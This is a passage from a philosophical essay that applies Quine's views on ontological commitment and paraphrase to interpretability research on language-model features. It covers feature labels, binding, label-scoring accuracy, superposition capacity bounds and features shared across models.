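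It is also unclear what the predicate is true of. In "the plate is round", the subject picks out the plate. A direction is active at a position in a text, but its label may describe something else. "Plural noun" is presumably true of the word at that position, and "French text" of the passage. "Deception" could apply to at least three things. The passage may be about deception, a character in it may be lying, or the model may be about to deceive the user. One direction could be active in all three cases. An auditor mainly wants to know whether the model is deceiving anybody, and can't tell from the label "deception".

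The Golden Gate Bridge is an object, not a property of any text, yet Williams and colleagues list it, alongside curves and positive sentiment, as something that researchers call a feature when they mean a property of the input. The relevant texts share the property of mentioning the bridge.

This feature looks at first like Quine's "pegasizes", a predicate made out of a name. However, "pegasizes" is meant to be true of Pegasus and nothing else, while the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active at thousands of positions, none of which is a bridge. It corresponds to "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge", and that phrase still contains the name. To eliminate the name in Quine's way, we would need a verb that is true of the bridge alone, say "goldengates", and the feature would then be for positions that mention something that goldengates. Its activity on a set of texts can't show that its content is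 as specific as that. If it were just as active on descriptions of an exact replica in another city, "mentions a bridge of this design" would fit equally well. (Researchers have also used such a feature to change what a model writes about, but that bears on what the feature causes.)

### Red, water and snow

Features come in degrees and lack subjects, so they are easier to compare with a child's earliest words than with adult predicates.

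In *Word and Object*, Quine describes how a child might learn "Mama", "red" and "water". At first each is a one-word sentence. The child says it when the right sort of thing is happening, and adults reward or correct the child's use of it. Adults think of the mother as a single body that comes and goes, of red as scattered over many objects, and of water as a kind of stuff. The child doesn't make these distinctions, and learns only how much of what goes on counts as each. Quine imagines the child greeting all three in the same way: "Hello! more mama, more red, more water."

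To learn "apple", a child has to learn how much of the scene counts as apple, and also how much counts as an apple and how much as another. Quine calls this divided reference, and points out that it is hard to tell when a child has mastered it. A child who says "apples" in front of a heap may have learned only that "apples" is the word for apple stuff in heaps. We can rule this out only by talking to the child with phrases like "that apple", "the same apple" and "another apple".

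In *Individuals* (1959), Strawson discussed similar sentences that adults use, such as "it is raining here" and "there is snow there", which he called feature-placing. As Han explains, the feature in such a sentence is typically a general kind of stuff, not a particular thing or a property of particular things. "There is snow there" doesn't pick out an object and describe it as snowy. Strawson and the interpretability researchers chose the same word by a useful coincidence.

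An active direction seems closer to "snow here" than to "the plate is round". The position in the text provides the "here" and the direction provides the "snow". Activation comes in amounts, as stuff like snow does. We also don't have to look for a subject, because "it is raining" has none except an "it" that refers to nothing. This comparison makes the Golden Gate Bridge feature less puzzling too. A direction that is active wherever there is some Golden Gate Bridge in the text need not name an individual, just as a child who says "Mama" whenever there is some Mama around has not yet named one.

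This account must be incomplete for language models, since they pass Quine's test for children. Given a story with two apples in it, they can answer questions about which one the boy ate. Directions for "apple", "red" and "green" are not enough for that. "A red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle" use the same four directions, one for each colour and shape. If a model had only the sum of those directions at the end of each sentence, the sum would be the same for both, and the model couldn't determine what colour the square was. It also needs some way to represent which colour belongs to which shape.

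### How models tie attributes to entities

Researchers call this binding. In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that models do it with tags they called binding IDs. On their account, the model adds the same vector to the activations for a person and for that person's attribute, adds a different vector for the next pair, and later uses these tags to match each person with the right attribute.

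Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) point out in *Mixing Mechanisms* that early studies of binding, including Feng and Steinhardt's, used lists of only two or three groups. Their own study tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on lists of up to 20 groups. In a short version of the task, the model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and is then asked what Tim loves. Without intervention, it answers "tea". The researchers then replaced the activation at the last token, at a chosen layer, with one from a second run. In that run, Joe loved ale, Ann loved pie, Pete loved jam and Tim loved tea, and the question was about Ann.

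They chose the two lists so that the answer would show what information the transplanted activation carried. If it carried a position in the list, the model would look up the second clause of the original list and answer "jam". If it carried the name "Ann", the model would look up Ann in the original list and answer "ale". If it carried a pointer to the word "pie", the model would answer "pie".

Researchers had mostly assumed that models use position, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this was true for clauses near the beginning or end of a list. In the middle of a list of 20, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and the models relied more on the name and the pointer. A simple causal model that combined all three mechanisms predicted next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

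So a model finds Ann's favourite food by using information about which clause to look in, or which word goes with which, rather than a direction for pie or a direction for Ann. In "Fa", the schema for a predication, this information would correspond less to the "F" or the "a" than to the fact that they are joined. But a filing system that kept "Ann" and "pie" in the same folder could pass the same test by finding "pie" when we asked for "Ann", and we wouldn't say that it described Ann as a lover of pie.

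Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, looked for something more abstract. They trained small networks from scratch to complete patterns. Each network was given three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by the first two tokens of a new set, and had to supply the third. If the tokens were words, the right answer after "cat dog dog, sun hat" would be "hat", and after "cat dog cat, sun hat" it would be "sun". Li and Webb wanted to find out whether a network represented the roles A and B separately from the tokens that filled them, so they averaged its activations at the third token over many ABA examples and, separately, over many ABB examples. In a new example, they subtracted the average for its own pattern and added the average for the other. They counted a flip if the network then gave the answer that fit the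 other pattern.

Networks trained on 200 examples almost never flipped their answers, and networks trained on 100,000 or more always did. The small training sets produced networks that couldn't do the task on new examples, so it is more interesting to compare networks that could. In some training runs each word appeared only as an A or only as a B, and in others any word could take either role. Both kinds of network got nearly everything right on new examples like those they had trained on. But the intervention flipped the answers of the networks trained with flexible roles 98% of the time, and almost never flipped the answers of the others. The networks trained with fixed roles had apparently learned which words were As and which were Bs. With a small vocabulary, they failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles.

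In a second task, Li and Webb found that the variety of the training data also affected whether binding IDs appeared. The pattern task is more suggestive for a philosopher, because any word can play the part of A and the network treats it accordingly. This is much like the way words fill the place of "a" in "Fa", and the values of a bound variable are interchangeable in a similar sense. These were small networks on an artificial task, though, and the roles were places in a pattern, so the second word of "cat dog dog" is not B in the way that a rose is red.

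### Does the model itself believe in properties?

Quine's criterion, that to be is to be the value of a variable, is hard to apply to a network because it is a test for theories, and a theory consists of sentences. A direction is not a sentence and can't be true or false, so it has no ontological commitments. The roles in Li and Webb's networks have none either, because even if they work something like variables, they lack the "there is" that turns a variable into a claim about what exists. An active direction for French therefore doesn't commit the model to the existence of Frenchness, although a researcher who writes a sentence about the direction may be committed to it.

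Language models do produce sentences, however. A chatbot might write "there are several virtues that good doctors and good teachers share". Anyone who asserts that sentence and means it literally is committed to the existence of virtues, but it is unclear whether the chatbot asserts it.

Cappelen and Dever discuss a simpler system, an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit, whose output includes "Lucie is high risk". They argue in earlier chapters that this output could refer to Lucie and to the property of being high risk. But someone reading out a list can mention a person and a property without saying that the person has the property. So Cappelen and Dever ask what it would take for SmartCredit to predicate the property of Lucie.

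Cappelen and Dever start from the view, which they take from the philosophers Scott Soames and Peter Hanks, that predication is something a thinker does. Soames regards it as too basic to define. Hanks describes it as sorting things into groups, which needs no language. For example, he counts it as predication when trained wasps fly towards objects that smell of TNT. Cappelen and Dever also propose that an act is predication if its function, meaning what evolution or design has set it up to do, is to produce judgements that guide action.

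For an AI system, the proposal shifts the question to where the system's functions come from. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the functions might come from the designers' intentions, from whatever helps the system survive, or from the purposes of the people and the machine taken together. They don't choose between these options, and they don't say which internal state of SmartCredit, if any, would do the predicating.

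Cappelen and Dever then ask separately whether SmartCredit takes a stand on what it predicates. They call this "commitment", by which they mean standing behind a claim, not Quine's ontological commitment. Soames thinks that predication can occur without it, since a person can imagine a thing as red without believing that it is. Hanks thinks that predicating already involves taking a stand. Cappelen and Dever assume for the sake of argument that Soames is right, and ask what would have to be added to predication to produce commitment. Philosophers have explained assertion by its rules, its effects, its causes, or the obligations it brings, such as having to withdraw a claim shown to be false. Cappelen and Dever leave it to future research whether an AI system can follow a rule or have an obligation. One of them doubts that assertion is a useful category at all.

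Followers of Quine will notice that this whole discussion assumes there are properties. Cappelen and Dever speak of referring to the property of being high risk and then predicating it of Lucie. On Quine's account, predication only joins a general term to a singular one, so it doesn't involve referring to a property. Most of what Cappelen and Dever say still holds on Quine's account. We can ask whether SmartCredit applies "high risk" to Lucie, and whether it does so in order to guide action, without supposing that "high risk" names anything. Hanks's talk of sorting is especially easy to adapt, because we can group Lucie with other high-risk people without supposing that there is a property they share.

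Experiments could help answer some of these questions. To test for predication on the view that it guides action, researchers could look for an internal state that ties "high risk" to Lucie and not to another applicant, change it, and see whether the system's decision about her loan changes. They could start with the methods of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. To separate predicating from taking a stand, researchers could compare a model answering a factual question with one writing the same sentence for a character in a novel, and check whether some state distinguishes the two cases and affects what the model does next. They could also show the model that its claim was wrong and see whether it gives up the claim and whatever it had inferred from it.

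Being able to read a concept off a model's activations is much weaker evidence. Joshi and colleagues complain that researchers often imply that a model "has this concept" when they have shown only that a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, predicts a label. Their example is BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes could predict a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, but probes of similar capacity could also learn labels that experimenters had assigned at random. When other researchers removed the information about parts of speech, BERT's predictions hardly got worse, so BERT seems to have made little use of it.

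None of these experiments would show that a model believes in properties, and not just in things like red roses and high-risk borrowers. The relevant evidence is which sentences the model produces and which restatements of them it will accept. Quine thought we have to put this question to the speaker, and we can put it to a chatbot. It may well agree with McX that red things have something in common, and then agree with Devitt in the next conversation that they are simply all red. A person who did that would not have made up their mind about properties, and there seems to be no reason to judge the chatbot differently.

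## Restating a claim about one feature

We can find out what a claim about a feature commits its author to by restating it. Quine never set out a recipe for this. His examples suggest one that works for claims about features:

1. Write the claim as a full sentence. The label "French text" is neither true nor false by itself, but "this direction at layer 20 fires on French text" is one or the other. (A direction fires at a position if it is active there.)
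2. Turn the label into a predicate of text positions or activations. "French text" becomes "is in a French passage", which is true or false of each position.
3. Mark every bound variable. Words like "some", "every" and "there is" usually introduce one. So does "the", because "the French feature" implies that there is exactly one such thing.
4. Restate the sentence so that its variables range over fewer kinds of thing.
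5. Record what is left over: the kinds of thing that the variables still range over, any new predicates, and anything in the original that the restatement fails to capture.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine at least sometimes held that a theory is committed to a kind of thing only if every acceptable paraphrase of it in logical notation is also committed to that kind of thing. On this view, one acceptable paraphrase that isn't committed to properties is enough to show that the original claim isn't either. Failing to find such a paraphrase proves much less, since someone else might find one.

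The second step takes some care because labels can be vague. "French text" might be true of every position in a French passage, or of French words anywhere, including "déjà vu" in an English novel. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, reduce this vagueness by writing labels as patterns. One pattern matches the exact string "color", another also matches variants such as "coloring", and a third matches words for colours, such as "red" and "blue". A pattern can also require a context, such as politics, so that a colour word counts in "Green Party" but not in "green apple". In most of their tests, these patterns were about as accurate as ordinary labels. Someone still has to judge what counts as a colour or as politics, but the pattern makes it clearer which words to judge.

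### A model with two numbers

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers each, and we look at four text positions, t1 to t4. The three directions u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and w = (0.8, 0.6) all have length 1. A direction fires at a position if its dot product with the activation there is above 0.5. The model predicts that the next word will be French if 4x − 2 is positive, where x is the first number of the activation.

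| Position | Activation | Strength along u | Strength along v | Strength along w | 4 × first number − 2 | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 6 | French |
| t2 | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 10 | French |
| t3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | English |
| t4 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | English |

All three directions fire at t1, t2 and t3, where the model also predicts a French word, and none fires at t4. The passage at t3 is English, but t3 could be the end of "the French word for bread is".

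### Positions, numbers and vectors

We can treat "u fires at" in the sentence "u fires at t1" as a single predicate, much as Quine treats "for the sake of" as a single preposition, and say that t1 "u-fires". The original sentence seems to relate a direction to a position, but the restatement, "there is an x such that x is t1 and x u-fires", has only one variable, which ranges over positions. A position need not be abstract if it is a place in one particular run of the model. Someone could learn to apply "u-fires" by watching a lamp that lights up at the right moments, without knowing that u is a list of numbers.

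This restatement needs little ontology but a large ideology, since a dictionary with 16,384 directions would need 16,384 unexplained predicates. We also couldn't explain why "u-fires" and "w-fires" are true of the same positions in the toy model, although anyone who knows the numbers can work it out.

The sentence "u fires at t1 with strength 2" adds a number. Following Quine's treatment of length in miles, we can say that there is an x and an n such that x is t1, n is 2, and n is the u-strength of x, where n ranges over numbers. We could avoid the variable n with another predicate, "u-fires-at-2", but that doesn't work for the model's rule about French words. The rule is that for every position x and every number n, if n is the first number of the activation at x, then the model predicts a French word at x if and only if 4n − 2 is positive. Without a variable for numbers, we would need a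 separate sentence for every value the activation might have, and nothing would connect those sentences.

The claim "u is at right angles to v" means that the dot product of the two directions is zero, which it is: 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. It can't be restated as "u and v never fire together", because they fire together at three of the four positions, at equal strength each time. The claim is about two lists of numbers. It mentions no position and would be true even if nobody ever ran the model. So the restatement has to be that there is an x and there is a y such that x is the vector (1, 0), y is the vector (0, 1), and their dot product is 0. These variables range over vectors. A vector of this kind is an ordered pair of numbers, and logicians can construct ordered pairs from classes, so someone who already accepts numbers and classes can accept vectors without assuming any further kind of object.

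Claims about features therefore still refer to many abstract objects after we restate them. Quine accepted objects of this kind because science needs mathematics, and interpretability can hardly do without dot products. A nominalist could accept "t1 u-fires" but would have trouble with the claims about strengths and right angles. However, none of these claims requires a property of Frenchness, and none so far has mentioned French.

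### What "fires on French" means

The sentence "u fires on French" does mention it. The sentence could mean that for every position x, if x is French, then u fires at x, which is true because u fires at t1 and t2, the only French positions. It could also mean that for every position x, if u fires at x, then x is French, which is false because u fires at t3, which isn't French. Most people who write such a sentence probably mean it more loosely, as when they say that dogs bark, and wouldn't withdraw it because of one exception.

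The label is more informative when treated as a generalisation with a stated error rate. The direction u fires at every French position, and two of its three firings are on French. The variables in this claim range over positions and, for the counts, numbers, while "French" is a predicate throughout.

Whether t3 is an error also depends on the label. If we had labelled u "a French word comes next", the firing at t3 would be correct. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguish descriptions of what makes a feature fire from descriptions of what it contributes to the output. They regard both kinds of description as hypotheses that have to predict something before anyone relies on them.

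Papers usually report the two kinds of error as precision and recall. These are easy to get backwards because their values swap depending on whether we use the direction to detect French or the label "French" to predict where the direction fires. If we use u to detect French, its precision is the share of its firings that are on French, 2/3, and its recall is the share of French positions where it fires, 1. Studies that score labels usually do the reverse, giving a judge the label and asking where the direction fires. A judge who relies on "French" will pick t1 and t2. Both are right, so the precision is 1, but the judge misses the firing at t3, so the recall is 2/3.

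### How accurate labels are

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, scored the labels of 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. Each feature was specific to one of 15 languages, including French. GPT-4.1 wrote each label from the 40 examples that activated the feature most. A language model then used the label to classify 100 other examples, half of which activated the feature. It predicted whether the feature was active anywhere in a sentence in one test, called detection, and whether it was active on highlighted words in another, called fuzzing. The median accuracy was 75% for detection and 76% for fuzzing, compared with 50% for guessing.

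Average precision was 0.85 and average recall was 0.64, so the judge was usually right when it expected a feature to fire, but it missed more than a third of the firings. Andrylie and colleagues explain that the labels describe the strongest firings, while the test also included weak ones. The strongest firings can also be misleading. One feature that met their criteria for being specific to Japanese was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words.

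The precision would be lower if firings were rarer. In a test with 50 firings and 50 non-firings, these averages correspond to about 32 correct predictions of firing and 6 false alarms. If the feature fired on only 100 of 1,000 examples and the judge made mistakes at the same rates, there would be about 64 correct predictions of firing and over 100 false alarms, so most of the judge's predictions of firing would be wrong.

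Human judges made the same kind of mistake in *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which studies a medical search model. Five medical experts read labels and predicted whether features would fire on 30 passages. Their averaged answers were right for 27 passages, and in the other three a feature fired when they had predicted it wouldn't. The sample was favourable, since the features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores.

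Labels can also be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the feature will probably be labeled "Tom", and that label will get a perfect score on the data. In an informal check, about half the labels were nearly perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Whether a study finds labels too narrow or too broad probably depends a lot on its non-firing examples, since testing on examples unrelated to the label lowers a broad label's score very little.

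A feature may also fail to fire on texts that its label seems to cover. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such failures without using labels. They showed a language model some texts that activated a feature and asked it to write similar ones. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The new texts seem to have been similar to the originals. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of those that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for texts that had activated it. One known cause is a more specific feature in the same dictionary. For example, a feature for mathematics may not fire on algebra if there is also a feature for algebra.

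Most features with good scores did better than this, but the exceptions matter to an auditor. If a direction labelled "harmful requests" fires on only a fifth of harmful requests, they won't discover that by reading the texts on which it fires.

A fuzzing score can be high even if the scorer ignores the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied these scores on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and their labels. Non-firing examples there had more highlighted words than firing ones, 3.6 on average against 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that only counted highlighted words, using the number expected in a non-firing example. It was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of example, whereas language models that had read the labels were right 83.8% of the time. Chen doesn't show that the language models relied on the word counts. In a separate test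 on text without such cues, one model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it had the right labels, and 0.01 when Chen shuffled them. So labels contain some information, but a score of 84% is not much evidence that a particular label is good.

### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is probably to treat a label as a name. In the collection that McCann examined, 82.1% of features shared their label with at least one other. The claim "the model uses a plural-noun feature" can be written with a variable as "there is an x such that x carries the label 'plural nouns' and the model uses x". This doesn't commit us to any particular feature, just as "there are elephants" doesn't commit us to any particular elephant. More precise labels won't necessarily help. The patterns that Boggust and colleagues use are clearer as predicates, but they also describe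 similar features more consistently, so they are probably worse names.

A high detection score also doesn't identify a feature. In the toy model, u, v and w fire at the same three positions, so any label gets the same score for all three. Yet they are different directions, and the model's rule for French words uses only the first number, which v ignores. McCann proves the general point for features that fire on exactly the same texts, and suggests a different test, in which a judge tries to use the label to tell texts where only one feature fires from texts where only a similar feature fires. We would need more text to run this test on u and v, because neither fires without the other at any of the toy model's four positions. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly count success on unseen examples as moderate evidence for a label, and ask for difficult near-misses and comparisons with similar features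 for stronger evidence.

"This feature scores 0.9" is short for a claim about a direction, a label, a sample of texts and a judge, though people quote the score as if it belonged to the feature alone. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features repeatedly while changing the source of the texts, the random sample of examples, the model that wrote the labels, or the wording. Together, these choices explained more of the variation in scores than the design of the autoencoder did. With three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features on one random sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as they would by chance.

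Finally, a restatement can turn a predicate into a property. The instructions for fuzzing in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describe male pronouns as "a certain feature of text" that the examples contain. Taken literally, this implies that there are features in texts as well as in models. But the judge only has to decide whether the highlighted words are male pronouns, and the instructions could have been limited to that question. The wording does no harm unless someone takes a good score as evidence that texts contain such features.

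### The survey's definition, restated

The definition of a feature in Barez and colleagues' survey is more general than any claim about u and harder to restate. With its variables marked, it becomes: for every φ and every c, φ is a feature for c if and only if φ is a geometric structure in the model's activation space, and the activation of φ both predicts and is causally relevant to the presence or expression of c.

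The variable φ ranges over geometric structures. A line is the class of all the points on it, and so is a curved surface. Each point is a list of numbers, so these structures are abstract things of a kind that Quine accepted. The variable c ranges over concepts, which he would have been much less happy about. (The phrase "causally relevant" also needs explaining, but marking variables doesn't help with that.)

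The definition doesn't imply that there are any concepts, just as a definition of "centaur" doesn't imply that there are centaurs. Someone commits to concepts when they use the definition to say that there is a φ and a c such that φ is a feature for c. For a concept with a name, such as French, a predicate can replace c.

Claims about concepts are difficult to restate when the concepts are unnamed. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if "there exist two distinct concepts" to which it responds strongly and for which it is causally relevant. If the concepts are French and chess, we can say instead that the neuron responds to French and to chess, and that not all French is about chess. A researcher who knows only that there are two concepts can't restate the claim this way.

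Quine accepted classes, but letting c range over classes of positions instead would make half of the definition trivial. The activation of u perfectly predicts membership in the class containing t1, t2 and t3, and any direction that ever fires perfectly predicts membership in the class of positions where it fires. Barez and colleagues avoid this by requiring a concept to be a distinct and reusable unit of information. To do the same with classes, we would need a new predicate for the classes that count as concepts, and nobody has yet explained that predicate well enough to apply it to a class that has no name.

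## Restating claims that count features or say they are shared

Most of the claims restated so far were about one direction at a time. Researchers also write that a dictionary has 34 million features, that deception features are rare, that a model can store more features than it has dimensions, or that two models share a feature. Anyone who makes such a claim seems to treat features as things one can count and compare, so what the variables range over matters more here than it did for the earlier claims.

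### Counting dictionary entries

Suppose a paper reports that a dictionary has 34 million features. The easiest restatement is that it has 34 million entries, each a list of numbers in a file. In principle we could avoid mentioning the number by using Quine's method for the whooping cranes, but in practice we need numbers. His method would require a variable for every entry and a clause for every pair of entries to state that they are different, which comes to about 578 trillion clauses.

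We learn little about the model from the claim restated this way, because researchers choose the size of a dictionary before they train it. The dictionary in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) has 131,072 entries (2 to the power of 17), and the ones that Chou and colleagues used have 2 to the power of 14. These sizes are convenient for a computer. Some entries may also never fire on any text, and others have no label. In the 131,072-entry dictionary, 129,642 entries had an automatically written explanation. The number of different labels is probably lower still, since McCann found so many features with the same label.

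*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes conditions under which one dictionary size might be right for a given model. It starts from the hypothesis that there is a matrix A and a function z such that the activation on any text x is A times z(x), where z(x) is a long list of strengths, at most K of which are above zero. If the texts are varied enough to include every combination of features, then a smaller dictionary needs more features to describe some texts equally well. The paper compares this to ordinary language. If we delete one word from the dictionary and can still describe every situation perfectly, then some situation will take twice as many words, much as someone without the word "aunt" has to say "parent's sister".

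We would learn something about the model from a count of this kind. But real texts surely don't combine features in every possible way, and people disagree about whether such an A and z exist for a real model. The ontology is at least familiar, since the variables range over matrices, functions and texts, and Quine could treat the matrices and functions as classes.

### How many features a model can store

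Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can store five features in two dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how many features can be stored in a given number of dimensions. They define a feature as any function from texts to numbers, such as one that gives 1 if the text is a question and 0 if it isn't. Under this definition, features can exist without any language model.

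They separate two assumptions that researchers often conflate. The first is that the activation on a text is a sum of vectors, one for each feature, each multiplied by its feature's value. They call these representation vectors. The second is that each feature also has a probe vector, whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's value to within some error ε. In a sparse autoencoder, the representation vectors correspond to the writing side and the probe vectors to the reading side.

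The theorem is about the smallest number of dimensions that will do. Let d(m, k, ε) be the smallest d for which there are two matrices A and B, each with d rows and m columns, such that for every list z of m numbers between −1 and 1, at most k of them nonzero, each number in BᵀAz is within ε of the corresponding number in z. The columns of A are the representation vectors and the columns of B are the probes. For a fixed ε, Garg and colleagues prove that:

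- d(m, k, ε) is at most a constant times k² log m;
- d(m, k, ε) is at least a constant times (k² / log k) × log(m/k), as long as ε is greater than √5 × k^(3/2) / √m.

To prove the upper limit, they choose m random vectors of length 1 and use each one as both representation and probe. With enough dimensions, the vectors can be chosen so that the dot product of any two is smaller than ε/k. Since at most k features are active at once, the active features together distort any reading by less than ε. For the lower limit, they show that with too few dimensions, at least one probe must pick up so many other features that some k of them together change its reading by more than ε.

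The proof of the upper limit implies that 4k² ln(m) / ε² dimensions are always enough to hold m features, if k are active at once and we tolerate errors of up to ε. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions, so with k = 4 and ε = 0.5, the formula guarantees room for about 1.2 million features. Doubling the number of dimensions squares this figure, to more than a trillion. But with k = 8, the formula guarantees room for only 33 features, which is useless because we could fit 3,584 vectors at right angles with no error. So we can use the theorem to judge how storage grows, but not to estimate reliably how much a particular model can hold.

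The theorem is also strict, because the same two matrices have to work for every combination of k features, including combinations that no text contains. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguishes seven quantities that researchers call capacity, and stresses that capacity depends on how one is allowed to read the features. Suppose French text pushes a single number up and legal text pushes it down. Someone who takes a positive number to mean French and a negative one to mean legal will be wrong only about texts that are both, which hardly matters if both features are rare. But a linear reading leaves at least half the variation in each feature unexplained. The claim "The model stores a million features" is therefore incomplete until the writer explains how to read them and how accurate that reading is.

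In the theorem, m, k, d and ε range over numbers, A and B over matrices, and z over lists of numbers. A feature is a position in the list. The theorem would be equally true if the list described a radio signal, and one can accept it without believing that Frenchness exists.

To apply it to a language model, we have to add a claim about texts, for example that there are more functions from texts to numbers than the model has dimensions, and that the activation on any text is a sum of vectors, each multiplied by the value of one of those functions. That claim alone is trivially true, because we can split each of Gemma's 3,584 numbers into a positive part and a negative part, which makes the activation a sum of 7,168 such terms. The usual claim is interesting because it adds that few of the features are active at once, that we can read them off separately, and that somebody would care about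 them. Quine's method helps us see the first two conditions, which are mathematical, but we can't use it to decide which functions are worth caring about.

Even a count of vectors needs care, because a feature's representation vector and its probe can differ. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". Suppose the representation vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy", and the probes are (1, −1) and (0, 1). A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 3 has the activation (5, 3). The probes correctly give 5 − 3 = 2 for "cat" and 3 for "happy", but measuring along the representation vector for "cat" gives 5 instead of 2. This example has two features but four vectors, so a writer who restates "two features" as "two directions" has to say which two. The problem largely disappears if all the vectors have lengths close to 1, because each probe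 must then point in almost the same direction as its representation vector.

Treating features as predicates, each either true or false of a text, wouldn't save much space. Garg and colleagues prove almost the same lower limit for that case, with a threshold for each feature.

### "Humility is rare"

"Deception features are rare" can mean that few entries in a dictionary carry the label "deception". If so, it resembles "humility is rare", which is about the class of humble people and not about each of them. Quine points out that rewriting that sentence as "humble persons are rare" only makes it look more concrete. The claim about deception can be restated as "the class of entries labelled 'deception' is a small part of the class of entries in the dictionary".

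We can avoid classes if we know the numbers. We can restate "At most 16 entries carry the label, and there are at least 16,384 entries" in the same way as the whooping-crane example, with variables that range only over entries. But someone might know that fewer than one entry in a thousand carries the label without knowing how many entries there are. They can't express this with the same method, because they would need a separate sentence for every possible size of dictionary. Quine allows that we might eliminate the abstract objects from such claims, though "only in some pretty devious way".

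"Deception features are rare" can also mean that the features seldom fire. This is closer to "humble people are virtuous", since it makes a claim about each feature separately: for every x, if x carries the label "deception", then x fires on fewer than one text in a thousand. This restatement still involves classes, though, because its predicate compares the texts where x fires with all the texts in some collection.

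Measuring this kind of rarity is useful. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System* tries to match items that express the same thing in different notations, such as a theorem written in two formal languages, by comparing the features that fire on them. When all features counted equally, those active on more than 1% of the Pile, a large collection of text, contributed between 56% and 91% of the measured similarity. Nearly everything has these features, so sharing them is weak evidence of a match. Giving more weight to rarer features cut that contribution to 6% or less and improved the matching in all 78 comparisons. But a feature is rare only relative to some collection. A deception feature might be rare in the Pile and fire constantly on the transcript of a fraud trial, so anyone who calls a feature rare should name the collection.

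### What two models have in common

Suppose the attribute Quine's botanist finds in both plants is bearing spines in clusters of five. We can restate the botanist's remark by repeating the description: the first plant bears spines in clusters of five, and so does the second. Quine complains that many people insist that attributes are real, for no better reason than that the two plants "admittedly have something in common".

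"Both models have a French feature" can be restated in the same way, as "there is an x and a y such that x is a direction in the first model, y is a direction in the second, and both fire on French text." We couldn't use a single variable for both directions, because a direction in Gemma-2-9B is a list of 3,584 numbers and many other models use lists of a different length.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, studied sharing in small artificial networks, where they knew the features in advance. Each network had 8, 16 or 32 neurons and had to store and then reproduce lists of 64 numbers (the features), each of which was nonzero only 10% of the time. The researchers trained two networks of each size from different random starting points. Each network has a vector of weights for each feature, and a vector length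 of about 1 means that the network is storing that feature. They counted a feature as shared if the product of its vector's lengths in the two networks was at least 1. They admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and it would count a feature with lengths 2 and 0.5, for example, although the second network barely stores it.

Both networks with 32 neurons stored nearly all 64 features, but they spread the shared features over their neurons differently. Almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and compared dictionary entries instead of neurons. The match improved greatly for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, and was nearly perfect with 32. It got worse for the networks with 8 neurons, perhaps because those two networks had fewer stored features in common.

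We can restate the claim that the two networks share, for example, the 17th feature by saying that there is a vector in the first network and a vector in the second, that each contains the weights for the 17th number in the input, and that their lengths multiply to at least 1. The variables in this restatement range over vectors and numbers. The networks have the same training data, which is how we know which vectors to compare, but we don't need a third thing that is present in both networks.

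Nobody knows a language model's features beforehand, so researchers have to match directions by what they do. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) pairs the entries of two dictionaries to maximize their overall correlation. Even unrelated models have a best pairing, so the paper also tests whether the correlation could have arisen if the features were independent.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a case that looks harder for Quine, because there really is a third thing. The researchers translated activations from four families of language models (Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3) into a common space and trained one dictionary of 32,768 entries on all of them. They tested it by replacing a model's activations with the dictionary's approximation and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. On a scale where 0% is the result of replacing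 the activations with zeros and 100% is the result from a dictionary trained on that model alone, the common dictionary scored between 93.8% and 98.8%.

If one of these entries fires on French text from both Llama and Qwen3, then a single object, the entry, is related to both models. But it is part of the researchers' equipment, like the tape measure a carpenter uses to find that two tables are the same length. The entry is also a list of numbers, so a reader can call it "the shared feature" without needing to assume that there is a property of Frenchness.

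### Spiders and insects

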